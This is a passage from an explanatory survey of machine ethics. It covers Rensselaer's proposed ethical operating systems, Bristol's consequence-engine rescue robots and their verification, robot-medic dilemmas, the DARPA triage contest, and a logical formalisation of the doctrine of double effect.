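The simplest response to a contradiction is to reject the new module. Robert would stay a rescue robot, and somebody else would guard the prisoners. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest a repair, borrowed from work on inconsistent databases. The system would find a minimal set of premises that produces the contradiction, make the smallest change that restores consistency, and update the affected modules to match.

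Counting changes is a poor way to choose which premise to delete. In the drug example, deleting the ban on illegal acts removes the contradiction with a single change. Deleting the fact that the patient needs money does too, and the robot still obeys the law, but its beliefs no longer match the facts. In the camp, the repair with the fewest changes might be to drop the rule that protects detainees. The repair method would have to rank the premises, with the robot's basic prohibitions at the top, and leave facts about the world unchanged. Someone would have to decide on the ranking.

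Altering the modules to match may be harder still. The chapter allows a module to work in any way, "even by throwing darts at a wall", provided it comes with a logical description. The chapter relies on a theoretical result that first-order logic can represent any computation. But that result doesn't guarantee that anyone can write a short, accurate description of what a trained neural network will do, or turn an edited description back into an edited network.

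Later work from the laboratory treats contradictions more as a normal condition than as faults to remove. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider many artificial agents that report what they sense to an "adjudicator" agent, which must use the reports to solve an ethical problem. Bringsjord and his colleagues expect the reports to conflict almost routinely, and they have the adjudicator weigh them. A guard with several sensors and several commanders would be in much the same position.

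The other argument for putting ethics in the operating system is that it would prevent tampering. In a second parable, terrorists steal a NATO robot whose excellent ethical controls sit above the operating system, remove the controls, and use the robot. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare this to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can disable using instructions from the internet. Their claim that an ethical substrate would make such easy re-engineering impossible is too strong, because a well-funded thief who has the hardware could also replace the operating system, though that would certainly take more work. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) reports a later warning from Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield that a very simple change to an ethical robot's logic can make it unethical.

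### What the group had built

By 2015 the group had DCEC, provers for it, the demonstration with Robert and the sparkbot, and the SNARK proof, whose source code it published. It was still developing the four-layer stack with Tufts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the stack falls short of their own requirement, because DIARC invokes it only when a situation seems ethically charged, whereas the substrate is supposed to monitor every action and every change to the software. The substrate was only a proposal. The laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots, so it could add only high-level modules, which a thief or a careless technician can remove.

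The researchers also wanted a formal proof that the substrate works, but conceded that hardly anyone has the training to produce one. They had some hope for a US military research programme that turned parts of software verification into games for non-experts, although it had so far covered only writing the specifications, the easier half of the work. They also admitted that their logic left out emotion, even though people often avoid hurting others because they understand that it would cause pain.

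RAIR Lab (2022) also lists a 2018 chapter titled "Ethical Operating Systems". In the October 2019 lecture, Bringsjord and Giancola still presented such systems as something "we need". Their plan for an ethically correct robot called for choosing an ethical theory and a code, then formalising and automating it, followed by an ethical operating system. A figure of about $10 million appeared beside the plan.

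## One rescuer and two victims: the Bristol robots and the robot medic

In 2014, researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England tested whether a rescue robot could put itself at risk to keep someone else from harm. Twice a second, the robot simulates what would happen to itself and to others nearby under each of its possible next actions, and it chooses by the results, without a theorem prover or a list of duties. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the part that does this a consequence engine. Once the robot could save one victim, the researchers gave it two to save at the same time.

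### Simulating, scoring and choosing

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it. Robohub describes the engine's role as identifying what the robot should *not* do. Each round begins with the current position and heading of everyone in the area. For each action on its list, the engine simulates the robot carrying it out while the others continue on their way, and records what happens to each of them. An evaluator then scores each outcome for danger, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. An ethical rule sorts the actions, and the engine sends the results to the controller.

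In the paper's example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in. |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in. |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole. |
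| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in. |

Under this rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the least bad outcome for the human. Here the human's scores differ, and the lowest is 4, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. If all four of her scores were 10, the robot would pick an action that is safe for itself, which is sensible because it couldn't help her anyway.

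Under this rule, any gain for the human outweighs any loss to the robot. A robot would drive into the hole (10) if that were the only way to spare someone a slow bump (4).

Winfield and his colleagues noticed that this closely resembles Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. Some critics call such machines "safety plus", meaning that they only extend ordinary safety engineering to other people. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply that pulling a distracted child back from a hole is moral as well as safe, because of the intention behind it. They grant that robots have no intentions, but argue that their designers do. This is a fair defence of the designers, but it places the ethics in them rather than in the robot's reasoning, so it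 doesn't help show that the robot is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

### No victim, one victim, two victims

The robots were e-pucks, small wheeled machines made for teaching. The hole was an imaginary square, 60 centimetres on a side, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A camera system tracked the robots, and the researchers programmed the hole's position into the rescuer's simulation. A laptop ran the simulator at about 600 times real speed, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second round. That was enough to simulate about 30 actions, looking ten seconds ahead for each. Each action was a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the goal.

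Nobody could write 30 rows of danger values by hand for every situation, so the researchers used a formula. It gave points for closeness to the robot's goal and, whenever the simulation showed somebody in danger, more points for closeness to that victim.

A second e-puck acted as a proxy human. It could avoid collisions but could not detect the hole, and it drove straight toward the hole. The rescuer could save the proxy only by getting in its way, so that the proxy's collision avoidance made it turn aside.

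In the first trial, the rescuer was alone. Its route to the goal led through the hole, and it went around the hole every time. The second trial added one proxy human. Every time, the rescuer left its route, headed off the proxy and then went on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs for either trial.

They do for the third, in which two proxy humans started at equal distances from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, gives the exact counts for its 33 runs:

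- The rescuer saved one proxy human in 16 runs.
- It saved both in 3.
- It saved neither in 14.

The 14 failures are odd because, as Winfield points out, the rescuer clearly had time to save one of the two proxy humans. In the videos, it set off toward one, turned toward the other almost at once, and lost so much time that both reached the hole. Winfield called this dithering, and later admitted to a reader that saying the robot changed its mind took "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence".

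This happens because the engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of its earlier decisions. With one victim, this helps. The simulation assumes that the proxy human will keep going in a straight line, which is never quite true, and starting afresh corrects the error as the rescuer gets closer. But with two victims in equal danger, nothing commits the robot to the rescue it has begun, so a tiny shift in the measurements can reverse its choice.

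The scoring formula may have made the problem worse. If the points for closeness fall in proportion to distance, every spot on the straight line between the two victims has the same total score, because moving a centimetre closer to one victim takes the robot a centimetre further from the other, so a robot on that line has no reason to go either way.

The successes were due to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the rescuer was well on its way before the second appeared. In the three double rescues, the rescuer saved the first proxy human quickly enough to reach the other.

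Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two victims, but chose not to because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should settle such a rule, and because they wanted to see what a balanced dilemma would do to the robot. Ethicists may well need to decide which victim to save, but they are hardly needed to decide whether the robot should stick with a rescue it has begun. Almost any rule, even tossing a coin and sticking with the result, would probably have saved one victim in most of the 14 cases where the robot lost both. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this approach in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot faced with two equal evils picks one at random and keeps to it.

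### Humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to two Naos, the same kind of humanoid as Robert, the prison guard. One played the human and the other was the rescuer. The arena had two small tables, and the researchers declared one dangerous. The rescuer used the direction of the proxy human's gaze to infer which table it was heading for. It then compared at most five options, which were to walk to either table or to one of three points where it could block the proxy human's path.

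They calculated safety from the distance *d*, in metres, between a robot's final position and the danger:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot half a metre from the danger scored 0.92, one a quarter of a metre away scored 0.5, and one that had reached it scored 0.08. Another formula produced a single figure for how desirable each option was. If the human's safety score was above 0.75, the figure depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it was obeying an order. Otherwise, the figure was the human's safety score.

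Four experiments tested whether the robot respected the priority of Asimov's three laws: protect humans, then obey them, then protect yourself. Without an order, the robot abandoned a dangerous destination for a safe one. When the proxy human told it aloud to go to the dangerous table, it went. When the proxy human headed toward danger, the robot blocked the way, even though this brought it closer to the danger than the proxy human got. It also postponed an order so that it could block the way, and carried the order out once the proxy human had stopped.

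The new robot also guarded against needless switching by imposing an option only if its score beat the next best by at least 0.2. This margin helps the robot keep to a choice it has already made, but it doesn't help it choose between two proxy humans in equal danger, a case that none of the four experiments tested because each had only one. Neither rescue would lead by 0.2, so the ethical layer would impose neither, and the robot would presumably walk on toward its own goal.

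Combining everything into one figure can also lead the robot to leave a human in danger. Suppose a woman will walk all the way into danger unless the robot disobeys an order and blocks her path from a spot ten centimetres from the danger. Letting her go scores 0.08, which is her own safety. If the robot blocks her, she stops a safe distance away, so the score becomes the robot's safety, 0.18, minus a disobedience penalty of at least 0.75. That is below zero, so the robot would let her walk on. Vanderelst and Winfield designed the formula to prevent this, and the robot did put the human first in their four experiments, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

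### Checking every choice

A handful of runs can reveal a flaw like that only if somebody happens to stage the right case. Model checking can, in principle, find it without such luck, because a model checker is a program that tests whether a given statement holds in every state a system can reach.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker could handle it. They replaced the scoring formula with a ranking of who matters most. The engine first adds up the harm each action would cause to humans, who rank highest, and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then filters those actions by harm to the robot. A separate function picks the remaining action that takes the robot nearest to its goal.

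The physical arena has infinitely many possible states, so the model checker worked on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the human. It did prove that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in.

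A second tool, which calculates probabilities, showed that the conditional guarantee may do little to protect a victim. Human 1 never fell into the hole, but human 2 fell in with a probability of 0.719. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to human 2. The guarantee still held, because it applies only when there is a safe path and doesn't cover the earlier move that left the robot without one. As Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, the engine looks only one action ahead and can't detect that an action will lead to a situation with only bad options.

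They also checked the engine without the grid, giving it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, for a total of 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine selected an action that would put the human in the hole only if all the other actions would too. The engine always applied its ranking correctly, but the ranking was supplied as an input and was crude. It couldn't represent that the robot's destruction is worse than coming a little too close to a person, or that the same outcome may matter more in one setting than in another.

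The later system in Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, runs on real Naos. Here the part that chooses is a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs and with rules that say what to do when it has certain beliefs. The simulation still predicts what each option would lead to, but the agent no longer reduces the predictions to one number. It compares options two at a time:

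1. The option that keeps the human farther from danger wins.
2. If there is no significant difference, the option that better carries out a human's order wins.
3. If there is still none, the option that keeps the robot safer wins.
4. If the options remain level, the robot prefers a shorter walk when the human is close to danger, and otherwise a longer wait at the point where it means to block the way.

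Because obedience can't outweigh safety in this scheme, it gives the right result in the case of the woman and the disobedient robot. A threshold at each of the first three steps keeps small differences from deciding the choice, so two options that both leave the human well clear of danger count as equal. Another new part proposes places to block the human's path, but only when all the robot's ordinary options would leave her in danger. The 2014 robot had no such planner and could intervene only because every point on its grid was already on the list. A recorder, which the researchers call an ethical black box, logs the beliefs, comparisons and rule behind each choice so that people can later see why the robot made it.

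The researchers repeated the four kinds of experiment and added a fifth to test the preference for a longer wait. They report one typical run of each. In the fifth, the robot blocked the proxy human much nearer the danger than it had earlier, but it stood directly in the proxy's path instead of coming in from the side.

### What was proved and what was assumed

For the formal check, Bremner and colleagues turned Asimov's laws into three statements about the agent. The first is, roughly, that if the agent chooses an option, no other option would have been significantly safer for the human. The other two are similar statements about obedience and the robot's own safety, with exceptions where a higher law takes priority. With two options to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each statement took less than a minute to prove. With three options, the researchers gave up after a week.

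They then excluded some impossible cases from the model checking, in which option 1 is safer than option 2, option 2 is safer than option 3, and option 3 is safer than option 1. Distances can't form such a cycle, and the agent selects nothing in these cases because no option is best. With the cycles excluded, the three-option model had 1,708,076 states, and each proof took between 64 and 77 hours. They could now also prove that the agent always selects something.

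Bremner and colleagues also assume that no two options ever have exactly the same value on any measure. In an exact tie, neither option would beat the other, and under the published rule the agent would select neither. The proof that the agent always makes a choice therefore does not cover the balanced dilemma in which the first robot failed. An exact tie is very unlikely with real measurements, but this system has never had two humans to rescue.

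The proofs also take as given the simulation's predictions, which assume that a human walks in a straight line toward one of the objects in the room, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot is within half a metre. If a real person sped up or stepped round the robot, every proof would still be valid, but the person might get hurt. Bremner and colleagues say nobody can show that such an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. They suggest adding a monitor that reports when the world stops matching the assumptions.

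In the experiments, the robot chose among five options, not three. The result very probably extends to five, because a procedure that ranks every pair consistently will also rank a longer list correctly, but the model checker did not establish this.

It is also unclear what a verifier should prove. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some dilemmas have no agreed solution to check a machine against, and they don't think that asking the people affected for their values is enough to guarantee correctness. A verifier can check whether a robot always saves at least one victim when it can, but nobody can yet specify what saving the right one would mean.

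### Two soldiers and one health pack

Rensselaer's RAIR Lab took the Bristol result as evidence for its own approach. It describes the robot as paralysed by indecision because its morality was so minimal, and calls the outcome unacceptable. It compares the case to Buridan's donkey, which starves between two piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

The lab built a similar case in PAGI World, its two-dimensional simulated environment. A robot medic has a duty to give health packs to injured soldiers. It comes across two of them and has only one pack. The medic reasons in DCEC, the lab's logic of belief and obligation, and goes through three stages:

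1. It recognises the dilemma. It ought to help the first soldier, it ought to help the second, and it can't do both with one pack.
2. It looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If it finds one that satisfies its duties well enough, it takes it.
3. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose one of the soldiers.

The Bristol robot could not recognise the dilemma. Its two scores happened to be close, but nothing in its software represented that closeness or the need for a different procedure. The robot medic represents the conflict between its duties as a formula, which can trigger a search or a forced choice.

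The demonstration is still weaker evidence than the 33 runs in Bristol. It is a simulation in which the medic starts with a correct description of its situation, and the lab presents it as a video without reporting how many runs it did or how many failed. To divide the pack, the medic also needs to know that packs can be divided and that half a pack does some good, and a programmer who supplies those two facts has done much of the creative work. RAIR Lab gave the medic the commitment that the Bristol robot lacked, but it doesn't say how the medic picks a soldier when it has to, so the ethical question remains about as open as it was after the Bristol work.

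### The robot with the medicine

The project's other robot medic has a harder problem when it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone while carrying urgent medication to a field hospital. In the case of two soldiers and one pack, both soldiers are in front of the robot and have equal claims. Here, the Marine is lying in the road, but the robot is under orders to deliver the medication to patients elsewhere, and it doesn't know how many there are or what condition they are in.

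Matthias Scheutz, who led the project, described the scenario slightly differently to GCN, a government technology outlet. In his version, the robot must decide whether to drop its cargo and carry the soldier instead. This makes the conflict sharper because dropping the cargo may mean losing the medicine, whereas stopping to apply traction only delays it.

A consequence engine would have to simulate the hospital as well as the road, including who is waiting for the medicine and how long they can wait. The robot's sensors can't detect either. If the simulation includes only the people the robot can detect, it will always stop for the Marine, however many patients die for lack of the medicine. A logical medic can reason about people it has never seen, because its premises can refer to them. But it also needs a premise about which duty is stronger, and it will walk past the Marine every time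 if that premise always ranks its commander's order higher.

The slower deliberation that Bringsjord planned for such cases would still have to start from some ranking of the duties. Scheutz told GCN that whoever deploys the robots, not the researchers, would decide on the ethical rules, including this ranking, and he expected the rules to conform to national and international law. He also wanted the robot to be able to justify its decision in terms people understand, not just report that one course of action had the highest utility. Rensselaer and GCN both present the case as a question for the project, and neither reports a robot that answered it.

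### One dilemma in both systems

A small calculation shows where the two approaches differ. A robot medic stands halfway between two wounded soldiers, 20 metres from each. It walks at one metre per second and has one health pack, which takes no time to apply. Each soldier will die in 70 seconds without help. Full recovery counts as 0 harm, survival with a lasting injury as 4, and death as 10. The totals add up the harm to all humans, as Dennis and colleagues do.

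| Action | Left soldier | Right soldier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Whole pack to the left soldier | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole pack to the right soldier | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Half a pack to each | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A consequence engine needs the list of actions, their scores and a simulation that reaches far enough ahead. The medic gets to the first soldier after 20 seconds and to the second after 60, so the Bristol robot's ten-second look-ahead would show no benefit from any rescue. With a 60-second look-ahead, it could test only five actions within its limit of 300 simulated seconds. Five is enough here, provided that somebody has listed "half a pack to each" as a single action. Instead of scores, the logical medic needs its two duties, the facts that there is one pack and that it can be divided, and a standard for when half a pack is good enough.

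The last of these can lead the two systems to opposite decisions. Suppose half a pack leaves each soldier with a graver injury, scored 6 instead of 4. Dividing the pack now totals 12, so the engine gives the whole pack to one soldier and lets the other die. If the logical medic's standard is that a soldier must survive, it still divides the pack and both live. Both systems are working as designed. The engine's scores allow it to accept one death to avoid two grave injuries, while the logical medic's standard covers only survival and not how grave the injuries are.

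The engine guarantees that its choice has the lowest predicted total of all the actions on its list at that moment, but this doesn't extend to the next moment, when it will choose again. The logical medic's conclusions follow from its premises, and if its third stage works as described, it never stands idle between two soldiers it could help. Neither can guarantee that a soldier lives, because that depends on whether the engine's predictions or the medic's premises are true.

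If the pack can't be divided, the totals tie at 10 each, and the three designs break the tie differently. The 2014 robot would choose based on noise, then choose again half a second later. Each second the medic walks the wrong way delays it by two, one to go and one to come back. It can waste 25 seconds like this and still reach one soldier in time. (If the pack *can* be divided, it can waste only five before it is too late to reach both.) In the 2015 version, both rescues pass the filter, and the medic then picks whichever takes it nearer to its own goal. So a soldier might die because rescuing the other one takes the medic nearer to that goal, although nobody decided that rescues should be chosen this way. The logical medic chooses once and acts on that choice.

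A much simpler fix would also work in the engine. If it broke ties by going to the nearer soldier, the distances after one second would be 19 and 21 metres, and every further step would widen the gap in favour of the same soldier.

Winfield argued on Robohub that reasoning from consequences is more practical because a robot can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duties. The comparison partly supports him, since the Bristol engine ran on physical robots with live tracking data, while the medic existed only in a simulation that supplied its facts. But his group's later work moved some way toward Rensselaer's. The agent that Bremner and colleagues verified ranks its options by ordered laws and uses simulation only to find out which laws an option would break. Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone, because a simulation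 can supply the facts and explicit rules can define what matters and when to stop deliberating.

### Triage by machines

In the largest tests of rescue robots since 2025, people have mostly made the choice between victims. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a three-year contest in triage, the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need care. The contest ended in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas.

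Some 500 volunteers played the wounded. According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), the University of Maryland's winning team, RoboScout, found every casualty with its drones, robot dogs and medics, while medics working without machines found about half. The dogs estimate pulse from tiny changes in facial colour and breathing from chest movement. They never treat anyone. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that the rules kept ground robots at least two metres from the patients.

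The team's software, Morty, does rank the victims, using statistics from real trauma cases to calculate each patient's priority for evacuation. The results appear on the medics' tablets as coloured pins on a map, and the medics decide whom to treat or evacuate first (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes an exercise before the final in which the machines had ten minutes on the scene before the medics went in. In the same article, Derek Paley, who leads the team, said that some patients will live if a medic reaches them within ten minutes and die if not.

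The ranking influences who gets treated first even though a person makes the decision, because a medic with two dozen casualties and little time will probably go to the most urgent pins. Two pins of the same colour create the same tie as the two proxy humans did. The order in which a robot dog visits the wounded is also a choice between victims, since the last one it reaches is the last to get a pin.

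The contest did not grade such choices directly. In 2025, according to the results page of DARPA's *Systems competition*, teams scored points for each injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong answers. The 2026 final came closer, because DARPA scored medics and machines together on how quickly they found and prioritised casualties and whether they treated the urgent ones in time. Teams whose machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time earned 15 extra points. RoboScout's operators controlled theirs by hand for nearly 40% of each run, almost the most that the bonus allowed. The ranking is still unproven outside the contest. DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, noted in UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* that teams had trained their models mainly in simulated conditions and must still test them on data from real trauma patients.

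Other teams' papers also keep robots in a supporting role. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a team of ground and air robots that locates victims, measures their heart and breathing rates, and uses a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, to help responders find them. The system produces a report on each victim. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) goes further and calls its system, which took part in the contest's first round, a decision-making agent, but it still recommends human oversight and robots that aid experts without replacing them.

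*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) considers a service robot that chooses for itself what to do when several people in a public place ask for help at once. The robot holds an ethical profile of each person's preferences and circumstances, and its software runs a negotiation between the profiles. In simulation it decided within 1.5 seconds, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of user input. That is fast enough for a rescue robot, but the method needs a profile of everyone involved, and a robot would not have profiles for two strangers it found under rubble.

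## Self-defence and the doctrine of double effect

A robot that protects someone from an attacker may have to cause harm, not just allow it as a rescue robot does when it can reach only one of two victims. Philosophers often apply the doctrine of double effect to such cases. The doctrine began with self-defence. Augustine had held that private people may not kill even to save themselves, because doing so shows too much self-love. Thomas Aquinas disagreed in the thirteenth century, arguing that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects". Someone who fights off an attacker may intend only to save his own life, in which case the attacker's death is outside his intention. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention.

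Later Catholic writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect. The versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* come to four conditions for an act with a good and a bad effect:

1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

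The standard example compares two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. One bombs a military target and foresees the deaths, while the other wants the deaths because they will break the enemy's will. The doctrine can permit the first and forbids the second. Plausible versions also require the agent to look for a less harmful way to get the same result.

### Writing the doctrine in logic

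In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote these conditions in DCEC, the Rensselaer logic of belief, intention and obligation. They chose the doctrine partly because experiments suggest that ordinary people's judgements follow it, and partly because many legal systems use it. The doctrine also combines bans on certain acts with a weighing of good and bad results, so it doesn't commit a robot to either kind of ethical theory alone.

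Their program takes an agent, an act, a situation, a set of background premises and a time horizon *H*. Effects are fluents, the conditions that can start and stop, and a utility function μ gives each fluent a number at each moment. An act at time *t* passes if it meets these conditions:

- The prover finds no proof that the agent ought to refrain from the act.
- The net benefit exceeds a positive threshold γ.
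- The agent intends at least one good effect, and the net benefit still exceeds γ without the good effects that it doesn't intend.
- The prover finds no proof that the agent intends a bad effect.
- No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

The net benefit is a sum over every moment *y* from *t* + 1 to *H*:

Σ [ Σ μ(each fluent the act starts, *y*) − Σ μ(each fluent the act ends, *y*) ]

A sixth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, had to wait for a second paper.

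Two of these tests depend on the prover failing to find a proof. An act passes the first test if nobody has written a rule against it, although in 2006 the laboratory wanted robots to act only on a proof that an act was permissible. A prover that runs out of time also gives the same answer as one that has searched everything, and in first-order logic no time limit is long enough for every case.

In DCEC, an agent that knows its duty intends to do it, so its intentions come from its duties. The same rule made weakness of will impossible for Robert, the prison guard.

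"Used as a means" is harder to define, and the two researchers did it with a deletion test. Take the bad effect, delete every premise that mentions anyone or anything involved in it, and run the simulation again. If the good effect still happens, the bad effect was only a side effect. If the good effect disappears, the bad effect was a means to it. (The printed formula keeps the premises that it should delete and deletes the others, which is presumably a slip.)

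### Switching and pushing

The program was tested on two trolley problems. A runaway trolley is heading for two people, at positions 4 and 5 on the main track, who can't get out of the way. In the first problem, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 onto a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push the third person onto the main track at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills him. Each death has a utility of −1, and everything else has a utility of 0. The threshold is 0.5.

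The switch is permissible because it passes each test. No premise forbids it. It starts one death, worth −1, and ends two, worth −2 together, so the net benefit is −1 − (−2) = 1 for each moment counted, which is above 0.5. Nobody has died yet when the agent acts, so the formula works only if preventing a death counts as ending it. The premises include a duty to save both people, so the agent intends both rescues. If it intended to save only one of them, the other rescue would not count, the benefit would fall to 0, and the act would fail. Nothing makes the agent intend the third person's death. When the program deletes every premise that mentions him, the trolley still turns onto the side track and the two people still live, so his death is a side effect.

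Pushing him gets the same results until the last test. When the program deletes him, there is nobody to push, the trolley rolls on, and the two people die. His death is therefore a means, and the push is impermissible.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used 39 premises for the switch case and 38 for the push case. Simulating the switch case took 0.591 seconds without the act and 1.116 seconds with it, while the push case took 0.602 and 0.801 seconds. ShadowProver took 0.57 seconds to check bans and intentions in both cases. The deletion test took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. The times total a little over four seconds. The result matches most people's judgements, but it depends entirely on the deletion test, since nothing else distinguished the two acts.

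Whether an action meets the threshold also depends on the horizon. The switch gains 1 for every moment up to the horizon, so with a threshold of 100 it would fail with a horizon of 50 moments and pass with one of 150. A longer horizon makes the tests for intention and means stricter, because there are more effects to check, but it can make the test of net benefit easier to pass. The paper calls a longer horizon a stronger version of the doctrine, but this is true only of the first two tests.

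### A robot under attack

The paper does not include a case of self-defence. Suppose a robot medic is about to bandage a wounded soldier when an enemy fighter runs at the soldier with a knife. The medic can knock the fighter down, which will break his arm. A death counts as −1, as before, and a broken arm as −0.2.

No rule forbids the medic from knocking down an attacker. The net benefit is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is above the threshold. The medic intends to keep the soldier alive because it has a duty to do so, and nothing makes it intend the broken arm. The last test deletes every premise that mentions the fighter. Without those premises, nobody attacks the soldier and he lives, so the broken arm is a side effect and the act passes.

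The test would give this last result whatever the medic did to the attacker, because deleting an attacker always deletes the attack. Even killing him to make sure he doesn't get up would be classified as a side effect. The test works for the trolley because the third person there has nothing to do with the threat. In self-defence, the case Aquinas was discussing, it can't detect harm used as a means.

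That leaves the net benefit to limit the violence, and it gives some strange answers:

| Situation | Harm caused | Harm prevented | Net benefit | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medic breaks the fighter's arm to save the soldier. | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| The medic can save the soldier only by killing the fighter. | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| The medic can save two soldiers only by killing the fighter. | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
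| An enemy robot attacks the medic, and no person is in danger. | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The second row would forbid killing a murderer to save his victim, which is close to Augustine's view and not to Aquinas's. The formula counts lives regardless of who started the attack. A designer could fix this by giving an attacker's death a smaller negative value, but that would build a controversial theory about when attackers lose their claim to protection into a single number.

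The formula also lacks an equivalent of Aquinas's rule against unnecessary violence. If the medic could stop the fighter either by breaking his arm (0.2) or by breaking both his legs (say 0.4), both acts would pass, because the program evaluates each act separately without comparing it to a gentler one. Bristol's consequence engine, which ranks all the robot's options by the harm they cause, would handle this case better.

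Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a definition for planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A bad effect counts as a means if one step in the plan requires it and a later step produces the good effect. Suppose the medic plans to knock the fighter down, walk over to the soldier and bandage him. It can't walk over until the fighter is down. If the designer lists "the fighter is down" as the bad effect, it is a means and the plan fails the doctrine's test. If the designer lists "the fighter's arm is broken", no step requires that, and the plan passes. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what the agent is trying to do that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem is unresolved.

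### Reluctance

The sixth condition requires the agent to wish that it had not had to act, which would help to separate defence from revenge. If a sparkbot attacked Robert again, Robert might be justified in disabling it, but a robot with a grudge would welcome the opportunity and so would not meet the condition.

A second paper, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), splits this into two parts. The agent must want to be in a different situation, one that offers at least one permissible act with no bad effects. It must also believe that it would not do the harmful act in such a situation. The second part needs a counterfactual conditional, which plain DCEC lacks. The paper adds one by letting the prover drop some of its premises. "If φ were true, ψ would be" holds if some subset of the premises is consistent with φ and, together with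 φ, proves ψ. The prover derived the first part in 780 milliseconds and the second in 8.378 seconds, which is long enough for the fighter with the knife to reach the soldier.

This definition is easy to satisfy, because any suitable subset of the premises will do. Suppose a sentry's premises are that it is armed, that it is not at the hospital, and that robots at the hospital are unarmed. It can prove that it would be unarmed if it were at the hospital by dropping the first two premises, and that it would be armed there by dropping the last two.

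The reluctance also comes from the premises. The derivation assumes it is common knowledge that agents outside a dilemma choose acts with only good effects. A robot with that premise counts as reluctant whatever its other modules are doing, so the proof could clear Robert without anyone checking for the grudge.

### Triple effect

Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher, proposed the doctrine of triple effect to deal with a trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main track. If the agent switches the trolley, it will hit a heavy man standing on the loop, whose body will stop it. Without him, it would go round the loop and kill the five people from the other side, so the deletion test classifies his death as a means. Yet many philosophers think switching the trolley is permissible.

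Kamm's doctrine of triple effect distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* it will happen. In the loop case, the agent switches the trolley to remove the original threat. The trolley would then threaten to come back round the loop, but the agent goes ahead because it will hit a man on the track and stop. On Kamm's view, the agent doesn't act in order to hit him. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed the doctrines of double and triple effect and applied them to trolley problems. Double effect forbids the switch in the loop case and triple effect permits it. If the loop is empty and the agent has to shove a man onto it, triple effect forbids this as well, because the only purpose of the shove is to get him hit.

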